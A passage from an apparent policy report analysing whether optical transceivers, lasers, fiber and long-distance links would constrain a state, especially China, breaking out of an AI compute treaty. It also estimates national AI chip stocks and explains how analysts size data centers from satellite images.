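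| All Chinese makers | Nearly two-thirds | Modules supplied | Counterpoint Research |
| All Chinese makers | About 60% | Revenue | Counterpoint Research, Cignal AI |
| All Chinese makers | About 56% | Manufacturing capacity, 2026 | I-Connect007 |

Growth explains much of the gap between 27% and 34%. By Cignal AI's count, Innolight's share was 25% a year earlier, and the market doubled over that year.

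Innolight's own accounts fit these estimates. Its revenue was 38.24 billion yuan in 2025, according to The Standard's *China's Zhongji Innolight seeks 55 billion Hong Kong listing*. That is about $5.3 billion, or 28% of Cignal AI's $19 billion estimate of that year's market. Bank of America's estimate of under $13 billion would give Innolight over 40%, so the bank probably counts fewer products.

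Eoptolink, the second-largest Chinese maker, had $1.1 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, compared with Innolight's $2.6 billion. Innolight, Eoptolink and HG Genuine together held 51% of the market. Smaller Chinese makers include Accelink, Source Photonics and Cambridge Industries Group. Among American companies, Counterpoint Research estimates that Coherent had about 17% of the market's 2025 revenue and Lumentum about 6%. The much smaller Applied Optoelectronics had $81 million of revenue from these products in the first quarter of 2026.

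### Where the factories are

Some of this capacity is outside China. Innolight and Eoptolink have built large automated lines in Thailand, and Counterpoint Research writes that they often assemble and test modules for American customers in Southeast Asia. Cignal AI writes that Chinese makers are also expanding in Indonesia, and that Innolight uses a new brand, TeraHop, for its business outside China. Neither Counterpoint nor Cignal AI estimates how much of the capacity remains in China.

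The Chinese government could order Innolight to ship modules from Thailand to China, but the Thai government could stop the shipment. The Chinese government could also seize foreign-owned factories in China, where Coherent does some of its manufacturing.

Chinese makers sell most of their optical transceivers abroad. Innolight earned 90% of its 2025 revenue outside China, according to The Wire China (2026), and 권 reports that 61.7% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 came from the United States. TrendForce expects Innolight, Eoptolink and Cambridge Industries Group, which mainly serve North America, to hold about 46% of world capacity in 2026. Chinese makers that mainly supply China would hold roughly 10%.

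Counterpoint Research attributes the imbalance to US export controls on AI chips, which keep Chinese cloud companies to smaller clusters that use 100- and 400-gigabit modules. The leading Chinese makers therefore sell more than 90% of their 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit modules, by value, to foreign customers. In a breakout, Beijing would be taking over production lines that normally serve companies such as Google and Nvidia.

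### Lasers and signal processors

According to Quinn's *China, the FCC, and the Logic of Transceivers*, Chinese companies dominate the final assembly of optical transceivers and control the basic materials, but they depend on Western companies for the parts in between.

Chinese transceiver makers' reliance on foreign parts is clearest for DSPs. Innolight and Eoptolink buy their high-speed DSPs from two American companies, Broadcom and Marvell. In August 2026, I-Connect007 carried an announcement that Crealights, another Chinese transceiver maker, had secured future supply of 10 million DSPs. That is 33 times as many as a cluster of 100,000 AI chips needs, but an embargo could still block delivery.

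The main foreign suppliers of lasers are Lumentum, Coherent and Japan's Mitsubishi Electric. Chinese companies are further along with lasers than with DSPs. At least one already mass-produces 75-milliwatt continuous-wave lasers but is still developing EMLs for 100 and 200 gigabits per second. China's best domestic route to fast modules is therefore silicon photonics, which can use continuous-wave lasers instead of EMLs.

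The Chinese manufacturer Accelink (光迅科技) says in its *2025 年年度报告* (2026) that it buys some materials for high-end optical chips and some special components from outside suppliers, and that a few suppliers dominate the market for some of these inputs. It warns that import restrictions could delay production.

Innolight planned to spend about $700 million, 10% of the HK$55 billion it sought in its 2026 Hong Kong listing, on making its supply chain more resilient, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Innolight Seeks USD8 Billion in Hong Kong’s Largest Listing*. LEDinside's *ZJ Innolight Debuts on HKEX in Record IPO* describes the company's plans to hold reserves of substrates (the wafers on which manufacturers build chips) and laser chips. Such reserves would also help a government planning a breakout, whatever Innolight's reasons for building them.

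Cignal AI says assembly and testing would be the hardest steps to replace if Chinese modules disappeared, a limit that would favor China. LEDinside writes that the bottleneck on current growth has moved upstream to materials. Both can be right, but neither identifies what would limit China, which already has the assembly lines but would lack new deliveries of lasers.

Long links between sites need a different kind of module, which uses coherent optics. Cignal AI writes that Marvell, Acacia, Ciena and Nokia dominate the fast generations of these modules and make them outside China. Huawei and ZTE build their own long-distance equipment, so China depends less on foreign suppliers than that list suggests.

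### Switch chips and Huawei's pods

Huawei, H3C, Ruijie and ZTE make data-center switches in China. H3C and Ruijie use Broadcom chips in many of their switches, while Huawei designs its own chips through its subsidiary HiSilicon. Centec sells switch chips to other Chinese companies. As of 2025, its fastest chip ran at 25.6 Tbit/s, a quarter of the speed of Broadcom's Tomahawk 6.

Networks built with slower switch chips need more switches. A full three-layer network for 100,000 AI chips takes about 7,800 switches if each has 64 ports of 400 Gbit/s, twice as many as with 128-port switches. Three layers of 64-port switches can connect only about 65,000 AI chips, but engineers could get around that limit by splitting each AI chip's port in two and building two parallel networks.

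Huawei has instead put much of its effort into the network within a pod. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips into one scale-up network that fills 16 racks. SemiAnalysis counted 6,912 transceivers of 400 Gbit/s in each pod, or 18 per chip, compared with two or three per chip in an ordinary large cluster. According to SemiAnalysis, these transceivers have no DSP, so Huawei has already used a design at scale that avoids the part China finds hardest to replace.

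Sites with these pods would need little new equipment. The 384 chips together have about 49 terabytes of fast memory, eight times what a training copy of a trillion-parameter model needs for its parameters and optimizer data. So, as with Nvidia's NVL72 racks, only the gradients would have to leave the pod. In September 2025, Huawei announced an 8,192-chip pod, due at the end of 2026.

The pods don't help with chips from other makers. China's stock includes both Nvidia and Huawei chips, which use different scale-up networks and software, so engineers would probably give each type its own copies of the model and exchange only gradients between them.

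### Indium and indium phosphide

China has more control over indium phosphide, the material that lasers are made from. It refines around 70% of the world's indium, according to Borecraft's *China’s InP export trickle leaves the AI optics bottleneck intact*. In February 2025, Beijing began requiring export licenses for indium phosphide.

China has granted few licenses under its export controls on indium phosphide. Borecraft, a blog, reports that China cleared about 8,000 indium phosphide substrates for export in August 2025 and no more until late May 2026, when it cleared about 4,000. The price of a six-inch wafer rose from about $1,400 to $5,000. Yang's *China squeezes InP supplies, jolting US-Taiwan optics chain* describes the controls as a threat to suppliers in the United States and Taiwan. American executives raised the delays with Chinese officials during a visit in June, according to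 Particle.news' *China Tightens Indium Phosphide Exports, Straining AI Optical Supply Chains*.

Foreign companies are building more capacity. LEDinside reports that Coherent began expanding in Texas in June 2026 to quadruple its output of six-inch wafers, supported by a $2 billion agreement with Nvidia.

In a breakout, control of indium gives Beijing leverage but little equipment. If China stopped exports, foreign laser makers would run down their stocks and could have fewer lasers to sell months later. China's own factories would still lack the equipment and experience to turn wafers into the fastest lasers. But Beijing could use the threat of stopping exports to discourage an embargo. Cignal AI calls the situation "mutually assured destruction" because China could also withhold optical isolators, which protect lasers from reflected light.

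### American restrictions

US rules on exports to China don't ban optical modules as separate items, according to GII Research, but exporters have to check who will use them and in what system. Since 2022, the rules have also required a license to supply parts for Chinese supercomputers above a certain size. Rules aimed at Huawei have kept it from ordering chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC since 2020. Innolight and Eoptolink can still legally get American DSPs, so the US government has yet to use a large part of its leverage.

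The newer measures concern imports from China. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can refuse to authorize equipment on its Covered List, which names companies and products it considers security risks. In July 2026, it extended the ban to components made by listed companies, including transceivers, effective 13 October. Quinn notes that the rule doesn't apply to the largest Chinese transceiver makers because they aren't on the list.

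On 4 August, Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models (*US drafting ban on Chinese data centre networking devices, says report*, Business Standard). Officials hoped to publish the ban by the end of the year. The FCC would ban all new foreign models and then exempt many non-Chinese suppliers. Innolight responded that the FCC had issued no such document, and Eoptolink said it couldn't verify the report, according to TechNode.

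The proposal seems to have stalled since then. In mid-September, Lee and Cheng (2026) reported in *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* that Chinese makers had so far escaped the restrictions. On 25 November, Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026) listed drones, routers, power inverters and robots as the foreign-made products the FCC had added, and did not mention transceivers. The FCC could still publish the transceiver rule. It has kept acting against Chinese technology in other areas, and Tiền Phong's *Mâu thuẫn Mỹ* mentions a ban on devices that contain HiSilicon chips.

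A US ban on buying Chinese optical modules would do little to slow a Chinese breakout, because it would take no modules away from China. Over 60% of Innolight's business is with large US cloud companies, so a ban could leave Chinese factories with spare capacity. Over several years it might reduce China's production capacity, since TrendForce expects American buyers to turn to manufacturers outside China. Counterpoint Research thinks Western companies couldn't replace Innolight and Eoptolink within 12 to 24 months.

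### Whether networking would delay a Chinese breakout

The argument that transceiver supply wouldn't limit a large cluster is that manufacturers ship far more than one would need. TrendForce expects them to ship about 63 million transceivers of 800 Gbit/s or faster in 2026, up from 24 million in 2025, according to Borecraft's *InP is the real chokepoint behind every 1.6T optical module*. A 100,000-chip cluster with a full three-layer network needs 300,000 transceivers, less than half a percent of the 2026 total.

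The table gives the days of production needed for that cluster and for one ten times larger. It assumes the Chinese share of fast modules equals the Chinese share of all capacity.

| Capacity available to Beijing | Share of world output | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Chinese makers, including factories abroad | 56% | 3 days | 1 month |
| Half of that capacity | 28% | 6 days | 2 months |
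| Only makers that mainly supply China | 10% | 17 days | 6 months |

The speed assumed in the last row is optimistic, because the makers that mainly supply China build more of the slower modules. If they could make only 400-gigabit modules, they would need to make twice as many.

An embargo on DSPs and lasers would stop production once the factories ran out of parts. At 2026 volumes, Chinese makers use enough parts for about 680,000 fast modules a week. If half of these parts are in China, one week's stock there is enough for 340,000 modules. Transceiver makers almost certainly hold more than a week's stock because the parts are hard to get, and they also have finished modules awaiting export. China would therefore already have the foreign parts needed to network 100,000 chips.

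A run on a million chips would need almost nine weeks' stock of foreign parts. It is unclear whether Chinese makers hold that much, and they might have plenty of one part but too little of another. Large reserves are hard to build because supply is short. Lumentum expects to leave about 70% of the demand for some of its products unmet in 2027, according to Ekonomim's *Dev teknoloji şirketleri sırada bekliyor*. China could stretch its supply by using modules without DSPs, giving the top layer of the network a quarter of full capacity, or taking modules from data centers that do other work.

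China's supply of switches is harder to judge because nobody publishes an inventory. A cluster needs only a few thousand, and Chinese cloud companies have been buying and building switches for years. New switch chips take months to make, so a breakout within a few months would depend on switches and switch chips already in China.

Building a network for 100,000 chips would still probably delay a Chinese breakout by one to three months, mostly because of labor and testing. The argument that networking wouldn't delay China is therefore about right for the supply of transceivers but too strong for the network as a whole.

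### States that import their equipment

American companies design the DSPs and switch chips and make many of the best lasers, but the Chinese companies Innolight and Eoptolink supply most of the fast transceivers in American data centers, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026). If China cut off supplies, the United States would have to rely on smaller factories at home and the very large number of transceivers already in its data centers.

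A state with neither factories nor chip designers can use only the networking equipment already inside its borders. Suppose its 100,000 chips are spread across 12 serving sites, with about 8,000 chips each and no back-end networks. Full two-layer networks at all 12 sites would take about 200,000 transceivers, and half-capacity networks about 100,000. If the state has no large training cluster to take transceivers from, it would have to collect them from ordinary cloud data centers and telecom operators, many of which use slower modules.

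If the sites already had good internal networks, the state would need far fewer transceivers. Twenty sites in a ring with 100 Tbit/s links would need 10,000 short-range transceivers and 5,000 long-distance modules of 800 Gbit/s. The state could probably get the short-range ones by taking some from an existing cluster. The long-distance modules are scarcer, because a country has only those its network operators have installed or stored.

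An embargo on a state that broke out of the treaty would work only if both China and the Western suppliers joined it. Chinese makers could fill an order for 300,000 modules from a few days' production, and a couple of cargo flights could probably deliver it. A state with China's support could therefore get transceivers almost as quickly as China could. If China and the United States were both enforcing the treaty, the state could buy almost nothing legally and would have to smuggle modules in or synchronize its sites less often.

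## Fiber and coherent optical links between data centers

Manufacturers make far fewer coherent transceivers for links between cities than short-range ones for links within a site. They shipped almost 20 million fast modules for use inside data centers in the first quarter of 2026, according to Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026). Cignal AI's *800G Coherent Pluggable Shipments to Exceed $1B Revenue in 2026* (2025) forecast shipments of a little over 200,000 long-distance 800 Gbit/s modules for all of 2026.

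### How a long-distance link works

Ordinary transceivers encode data only in the brightness of the light, and most reach at most a few kilometers. Coherent transceivers also use the light's phase (the timing of its waves) and send separate signals in its two polarizations (the directions in which it vibrates). OIF's *Implementation Agreement for 800ZR Coherent Interfaces* (2024), the industry standard, specifies 16 possible forms for each pulse in each polarization. Each pulse therefore carries four bits per polarization, or eight in total. A module needs 100 billion pulses a second to carry 800 Gbit/s, plus extra pulses for error correction. The receiver mixes the incoming light with light from its own laser to measure the phase, and a digital signal processor removes the distortion from the fiber.

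Data takes the following path from one site to another:

1. The chips send their gradients through the site's network to a router at its edge.
2. Coherent modules in the router turn each 800 Gbit/s stream into light of its own wavelength, or color.
3. A multiplexer combines many wavelengths in one fiber. A second fiber carries traffic the other way, so engineers count fiber in pairs.
4. Amplifiers, typically one every 80 to 100 km, strengthen all the wavelengths at once.
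5. At the other site, a second multiplexer separates the wavelengths, and modules there turn them back into electrical signals.

Every amplifier adds noise, so pulses that travel farther can carry fewer bits. Juniper says its modules reach 450 km at 800 Gbit/s, 900 km at 600 Gbit/s and 1,800 km at 400 Gbit/s. Cisco claims over 1,000 km at full speed, but says the actual reach depends on the fiber and the amplifiers. *Lighting It Up* (Doiron, 2026) gives 1,700 km for the best modules, though Doiron works for Nokia, which sells them. Neighboring sites in Epoch AI's 23-site ring are about 210 km apart on average. That is too far for basic 800ZR modules, which reach 120 km, but well within the range of the longer-range version, 800ZR+.

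The routers at each end of a long link need large buffers. If the receiving router runs short of buffer space and signals the sender to pause, it still receives the data already in the fiber, plus whatever the sender transmits before the signal arrives. On a 210 km link, the round trip takes 2.1 milliseconds, and an 800-gigabit port sends 210 megabytes in that time. An ordinary data-center switch has about that much buffer for all its ports combined. Routers for long links therefore have separate memory chips that hold gigabytes.

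### Capacity of a fiber pair

The 800ZR standard defines 32 wavelengths, spaced 150 GHz apart. They fill the C-band, the range of infrared light that most long-distance networks use, and give each fiber pair 25.6 Tbit/s in each direction. Epoch AI assumes 64 wavelengths of 800 Gbit/s per pair. Fitting 64 wavelengths into the C-band would halve the spacing to 75 GHz, so a network with that many has to use a second range, the L-band, which needs its own amplifiers.

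Larger transponders, installed as separate equipment rather than plugged into a router, fit 1.2 Tbit/s into the same 150 GHz. Doiron puts the resulting capacity at 38.4 Tbit/s per fiber pair in the standard C-band and nearly 100 Tbit/s in widened versions of the C- and L-bands together.

| Equipment | Capacity per pair | Pairs for 100 Tbit/s | Pairs for 6 Pbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800ZR, C-band only | 25.6 Tbit/s | 4 | 235 |
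| 800 Gbit/s × 64 wavelengths, as Epoch AI assumes | 51.2 Tbit/s | 2 | 118 |
| 1.2 Tbit/s wavelengths, C-band only | 38.4 Tbit/s | 3 | 157 |
| 1.2 Tbit/s wavelengths, wide C- and L-bands | Nearly 100 Tbit/s | 1–2 | Just over 60 |

Marvell planned to send customers samples of a faster, 1.6 Tbit/s pluggable coherent module in the second half of 2026, according to Converge Digest's *Marvell Intros 1.6T ZR/ZR+ Pluggable and 2nm Coherent DSPs*. Volume production usually starts many months after samples ship.

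### The equipment for 6 petabits per second

Each link in Epoch AI's ring carries 6 Pbit/s in each direction, which takes 7,500 wavelengths at 800 Gbit/s each. Each wavelength needs a module at each end, so 23 links need 7,500 × 2 × 23 = 345,000 modules.

Epoch AI's $410 million estimate for the network doesn't include these modules. Cignal AI's forecast of about $1 billion in revenue from some 200,000 modules implies a price of very roughly $5,000 each. At that price, the modules would cost $1.7 billion, about four times Epoch AI's estimate.

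The estimate also leaves out two smaller items:

- **Switch ports facing inward.** Epoch AI's 240 switches per site have just enough capacity for the two outgoing links. The site needs as many ports again to bring the data in from its own network, which would raise the cost of switches from $120 million to about $240 million. Deep-buffered routers would cost more than the ordinary switches Epoch AI priced.
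- **Amplifiers.** Epoch AI estimates these at $500 to $1,000 per kilometer, or at most $4.8 million. With a stop every 80 km and one amplifier per fiber, 120 pairs need about 14,400 amplifiers, so this would allow only about $330 for each. The figure probably describes a route with few pairs. At a guess of $10,000 per amplifier, the total would be about $144 million.

These items raise the cost of the network from $410 million to about $2.4 billion, which is still only 1% of the cost of the data centers and racks. A state that leaves a treaty would have more trouble obtaining 345,000 modules than paying for them.

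A smaller model needs far less. The table compares Epoch AI's ring with rings of 20 sites that could train a trillion-parameter model.

| Bandwidth of each link | Wavelengths | Sites | Modules | Cost of modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Tbit/s | 13 | 20 | 520 | $2.6 million |
| 100 Tbit/s | 125 | 20 | 5,000 | $25 million |
| 6 Pbit/s | 7,500 | 23 | 345,000 | $1.7 billion |

Even 10 Tbit/s links would keep the trillion-parameter run's efficiency factor at 0.76 or higher, so a state could start with a few hundred modules and add more during the run. Low-communication training with 4-bit updates would need about 4% of one wavelength between two sites.

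### Supply of coherent modules

The 345,000 modules for Epoch AI's ring are about 1.7 times the shipments Cignal AI forecasts for 2026. A ring of 100 Tbit/s links needs only 5,000 modules, or nine days of shipments at that rate. Doiron cites analysts who expect more than 100,000 units in 2026 and more than a million a year by 2030. In June 2026, Cignal AI expected shipments to reach its forecast easily. Its founder, Andrew Schmitt, had said in March that people were telling the company its estimates were conservative, according to RCR Wireless News' *Inside the coherent pluggable flywheel* (2026).

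New orders can take much longer than nine days to fill. The modules need DSPs made with the most advanced manufacturing process, and lead times for these could exceed nine months because chip factories often give priority to AI processors, according to Lightwave's *Keeping up with production*. High-power tunable lasers are also scarce. The article's writer works for Nokia, which sells the remedy he proposes, combining more of the module's parts on one chip.

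Amplifiers and other equipment along the route are also hard to get. ServerNews' *Dell’Oro Group*, which draws on that research firm's data, reports that leading suppliers of optical systems were quoting delivery dates as late as 2028 in the third quarter of 2026. Large American cloud companies can sign long-term supply agreements, but telecom operators may get much less of the newest equipment than they want. Ciena, the market leader, had $7.7 billion of unfilled orders in June, almost five quarters of revenue at its current rate, according to 鲍's *Ciena电话会*. Its managers said customers were installing equipment as soon as it arrived instead of stockpiling it. Those customers would therefore have few spares for a government to seize.

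Under an embargo, the state would have to use modules already in its networks. Many run at 400 Gbit/s, so the 100 Tbit/s ring would need 10,000 of them. Bank payments, phone calls and the government's own traffic also travel over operators' networks and would have to share the remaining capacity.

### Unused fiber, lit fiber and new routes

Operators usually bury more fiber than they need, because digging costs much more than the glass. A pair with no equipment attached is called dark, and one in use is called lit. A state can therefore add capacity in three ways:

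- It can add wavelengths to lit fiber, which takes only new modules at the two ends if the amplifiers already cover the free part of the band. A C-band pair with half its slots free has room for 16 more wavelengths, or 12.8 Tbit/s. The state can get more by moving ordinary traffic elsewhere or cutting it off.
- It can light dark fiber by installing amplifiers at every stop along the route as well as modules at the ends. The buildings that house the existing amplifiers usually have power, though they may be short of space.
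- It can dig a new route, at Epoch AI's $53,000 per kilometer before the cable and equipment.

The table estimates costs for a link of 100 Tbit/s over 1,000 km. It assumes 125 wavelengths on four fiber pairs, $5,000 per module and $10,000 per amplifier. The times are rough guesses and are counted from when the equipment arrives.

| Starting point | Modules | Amplifiers | Digging and cable | Total | Likely time |
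|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free wavelengths on lit fiber | $1.3 million | – | – | $1.3 million | Days to weeks |
| Dark fiber | $1.3 million | $1 million | – | $2.3 million | 1–3 months |
| New route | $1.3 million | $1 million | About $54 million | About $56 million | 4 months to 2 years |

The research firm RVA expects operators to build 92,000 miles of new fiber routes to connect data centers over five years, or about 30,000 km a year, according to Fierce Network's *Here's how big the fiber shortage really is*. If a government could put a tenth of the crews doing this work on a single route, they would dig 1,000 km in about four months, or Epoch AI's 4,800 km ring in about 20 months. The government could waive permits and pull crews off other projects, but rivers, rock and cities would still slow them down.

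Companies are planning such links over several years. In Fierce Network's *Ciena's optical orders soar*, Ciena's chief executive, Gary Smith, says that three large cloud companies have chosen Ciena for links between training sites, in deals worth "hundreds of millions" each. He expected the first revenue in 2026 but most of the growth in 2027 and 2028, because the fiber takes time to build. A state that needed only a few fiber pairs for one training run could settle for less than these companies, which want permanent networks with a great deal of spare capacity.

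The short connections between sites and the backbone could delay a state with hundreds of sites more than the backbone itself does. Commercial data centers normally have fiber from at least one operator, but a small site may have only a few strands. If 200 sites each needed 10 km of new cable to reach the nearest backbone, crews would have to dig 2,000 km of trenches in 200 places. The state might do better to leave out the worst-connected sites or synchronize them less often.

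### The fiber shortage

Demand for data centers has made fiber scarce. TrendForce expects the world to need 577 million fiber-kilometers in 2026 and manufacturers to fall 180 million short, according to Asianet Newsable's *GLW, VZ, COHR In Focus As AI Fiber Shortage Drives Prices Higher* (2026). A cable with 100 fibers uses 100 fiber-kilometers for each kilometer of its length. Factories are running at 92% of capacity, and stocks have fallen from four months' supply in 2024 to one. The price of fiber for AI backbones will average about 2.8 times its 2025 level, and TrendForce expects the shortage to last until at least 2028.

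By May, large buyers were waiting 20 weeks for fiber and smaller ones up to a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers require 36 times more fiber* (2026). Fierce Network reports lead times of more than 60 weeks for ribbon cable, in which fibers lie side by side so that crews can join many at once.

Manufacturers can't quickly make more fiber because they draw it from preforms, thick rods of very pure glass, and a new preform plant takes 18 to 24 months to build. Lightera (2026), which makes fiber in the United States, announced an expansion in August that won't start to deliver until the second half of its fiscal year 2028.

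Michael O'Day, who runs Corning's fiber business, said in March that manufacturers had enough capacity to supply the federal program that extends broadband to rural areas, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Corning Exec Says AI, Broadband Driving Surge in Fiber Demand* (2026). Corning has an interest in reassuring the government, and his statement covered only that program, not the whole fiber market.

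Even a very large training network would use little of the world's fiber. Epoch AI's ring needs about 1.2 million fiber-kilometers, or 0.2% of the world's annual demand. A 4,800 km ring with four fiber pairs needs fewer than 40,000. At 2.8 times the price Epoch AI used, the cable for its ring would cost about $90 million instead of $32 million.

Russia's purchases for drones show how much fiber a determined government can get. Its drones trail thin fibers, which carry control signals that jammers can't block. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger massive fiber optic cable shortage* gives an estimate that Russia acquired 37 million miles (60 million km) of fiber in 2025, about 50 times what Epoch AI's ring needs. It also says that Russia imported 328,000 miles in August 2025, a much lower rate that would still supply the ring in a little over two months. Most of the fiber came from China,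 and a Ukrainian drone company says that some Chinese suppliers refused to sell to it. A state on bad terms with China could have the same problem.

### China's state networks

Three state-owned companies, China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, run China's long-distance networks. Beijing could order them to hand over wavelengths or dark fiber pairs without negotiating with private owners. Since 2022, a national program, East Data, West Computing, has encouraged companies to build data centers in the west, where power is cheaper, and to connect them to users in the east. Many of those links are over 1,000 km long, so modules on them might have to run below full speed.

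The link in China Telecom's 500 km test carried the equivalent of only four 800 Gbit/s wavelengths. A 100 Tbit/s link would need 125, which may well require dark fiber pairs. The most important unknown is therefore how many dark pairs connect China's AI data centers, and tests this small don't help to estimate it.

China is better placed than most countries if it has to build links. Its fiber makers include Hengtong, FiberHome and Yangtze Optical Fibre and Cable. In May, Hengtong and FiberHome were running at full capacity with orders into early 2027, but the government could move its own orders to the front. China could still run short of DSPs for the newest modules, but it could use older, slower modules over more fiber pairs instead.

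### Private networks in the United States

In the United States, the links best suited to training belong to cloud companies. According to Schmitt, five or fewer of these companies spend more on optical equipment in North America than all other buyers combined. Cignal AI estimates that links for training across sites need 5 to 20 times the bandwidth of traditional links between data centers.

Meta has gone furthest with pluggable modules. In early 2026, it began the first large deployment of 800ZR+ modules between training sites, plugging them directly into its routers. In January, it signed a $6 billion supply agreement with Corning.

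Carrying the full 400 Tbit/s of Microsoft's network between its Georgia and Wisconsin sites would take 500 wavelengths of 800 Gbit/s, or 16 fiber pairs in the C-band. At 1,100 km, modules with the reach Juniper gives would have to drop to 400 Gbit/s, which would take 1,000 wavelengths. Cignal AI reported in 2025 that Microsoft was evaluating 400-gigabit modules for very long links.

If the US government wanted to pool chips from several companies, it would have to connect their networks, because each company mainly links its own sites. Many of these networks already meet in the same buildings in large cities, where crews can run short cables between them. The connections might still lack enough bandwidth, since the companies built these meeting points to exchange customer traffic rather than gradients.

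## Records of where a state's AI chips are

A state that keeps most of its chips on a few campuses needs only a few links between cities, however many small data centers it also has. Two shares show how concentrated its stock is:

**C1 = chips at the largest site / all chips** and **C10 = chips at the ten largest sites / all chips**

Both count chips in H100-equivalents. If a state has 200 sites of equal size, C1 is 0.5% and C10 is 5%, so a run on only ten sites would take 20 times as long as a run on all 200 with no loss of efficiency.

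Analysts work out a country's total from sales and customs records, and the size of its largest sites mainly from satellite images.

### Total stocks

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips the largest designers have sold, using company revenue, prices and analysts' reports. Most of the estimates have a margin of error of a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. They leave out smaller chip makers, don't subtract retired chips, and count chips on delivery, which can be months before they start running. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* uses this method to estimate that companies had bought 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025.

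Sales records show who bought the chips, but a buyer may install them in another country. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* therefore doesn't estimate where chips are, though it assumes that most of those owned by Chinese companies are in China. Customs records are better evidence of location. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses them to estimate that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Those shares of the 20.2 million are about 14.5 million in the United States and 2 million in China.

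Estimates of China's stock differ by a factor of ten, mostly because they count different things:

- **Known supercomputers.** Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, give 231,000 H100-equivalents for China and 1,079,000 for the United States in October 2025. The figures seem to come from a partial list of large clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compiled 500 such systems, put 75% of their performance in the United States and 15% in China. The shares are more useful than the counts.
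- **Official statistics.** China reported 788 exaFLOPS of AI computing capacity in June 2025, according to Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*. An exaFLOPS is 1e18 FLOP per second, here in 16-bit arithmetic, so this is about 788,000 H100s. The research firm IDC projected 1,037 exaFLOPS by the end of that year.
- **Ownership.** Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the world's chips at just over 5% at the end of 2025, or about 1 million. This leaves out smuggled chips.
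- **Smuggling.** Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by then, with a median of 660,000.
- **Rented capacity.** ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up chips from all these channels and computing rented through the cloud. It concludes that China has access to about an eighth of the world's capacity, or 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

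| What the estimate counts | Date | China's stock in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Known supercomputers (Abecassis and colleagues) | October 2025 | 231,000 |
| Official total (Tao) | June 2025 | 788,000 |
| Chips owned by Chinese companies (Epoch AI) | End of 2025 | About 1 million |
| The same plus smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | End of 2025 | 1.3–2.6 million |
| Chips in China, from customs data (Epoch AI) | End of 2025 | About 2 million |
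| Chips in China plus rented computing (ChinaTalk) | About the end of 2025 | About 2.5 million |

About 2 million is therefore a reasonable estimate of the number of AI chips in China at the end of 2025. Customs records are also incomplete. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a difference Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling.

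The rented part of China's computing is the least certain. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calls the amount unknown but calculates that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could add more than 60% to China's computing. Little of this would help in a breakout, because the American companies could cut off access the same day. Chinese companies may also rent capacity in other countries, whose governments could cut off access too. American companies also have chips abroad, so the US government might lose access to some of those chips.

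### How analysts find large sites

To build its database of large data centers, Epoch AI starts with company announcements, news reports and social media posts, then looks for each site in satellite images. Its *Methodology* lists three features that distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: cooling equipment outside the buildings or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

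The analysts estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, 5.5 meters across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site gave almost exactly the same figure. They then estimate the number of chips:

**chips = power for computing / (power per chip × overhead for servers and other equipment)**

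Sometimes a company discloses the type of chip. Otherwise, the analysts infer it from what the owner was buying a few months before the building opened.

Satellite images can also show when a building starts running. At Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, analysts looked for water vapor above the cooling towers, cars parked in front of the building, and the colored smears that spinning fans leave in the images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of operations to June 2025 for the first building, May 2026 for the second and August 2026 for the third.

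About 80% of the power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The chip estimates can be much further off, especially in China. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* cut the estimate for Huawei's site in Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, although the power estimate hardly changed. The analysts had assumed every chip was a Huawei Ascend 910C, but they now think many are slower. The estimate for Alibaba's site in Zhangbei fell from 130,000 H100-equivalents in a June 2026 table to 32,000 in July.

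The database also leaves out many sites. It mostly covers data centers that opened in 2024 or later and will need at least 100 megawatts when complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States. On 3 December 2026, it covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Some sites, such as Amazon's standard buildings, are hard to measure because they have no visible cooling equipment. These Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips.

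Even less information is available about China. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat Epoch AI's figures for Chinese clusters as a lower bound. In a separate public dataset of clusters, Epoch AI removes the names of Chinese sites and rounds their sizes to one significant figure, so outside researchers can't place them on a map.

### The largest American sites

The five largest sites in late November 2026 were all in the United States, according to Epoch AI:

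| Site | Owner of the chips | H100-equivalents | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |

The concentration measure is easiest to calculate for 31 March 2026, because estimates of the sites and the total exist for that date. Epoch AI's table of sites lists New Carlisle at 690,000 H100-equivalents and the ten largest American sites together at about 3.2 million. The estimated total is 14.5 million, so C1 is about 5% and C10 about 22%.

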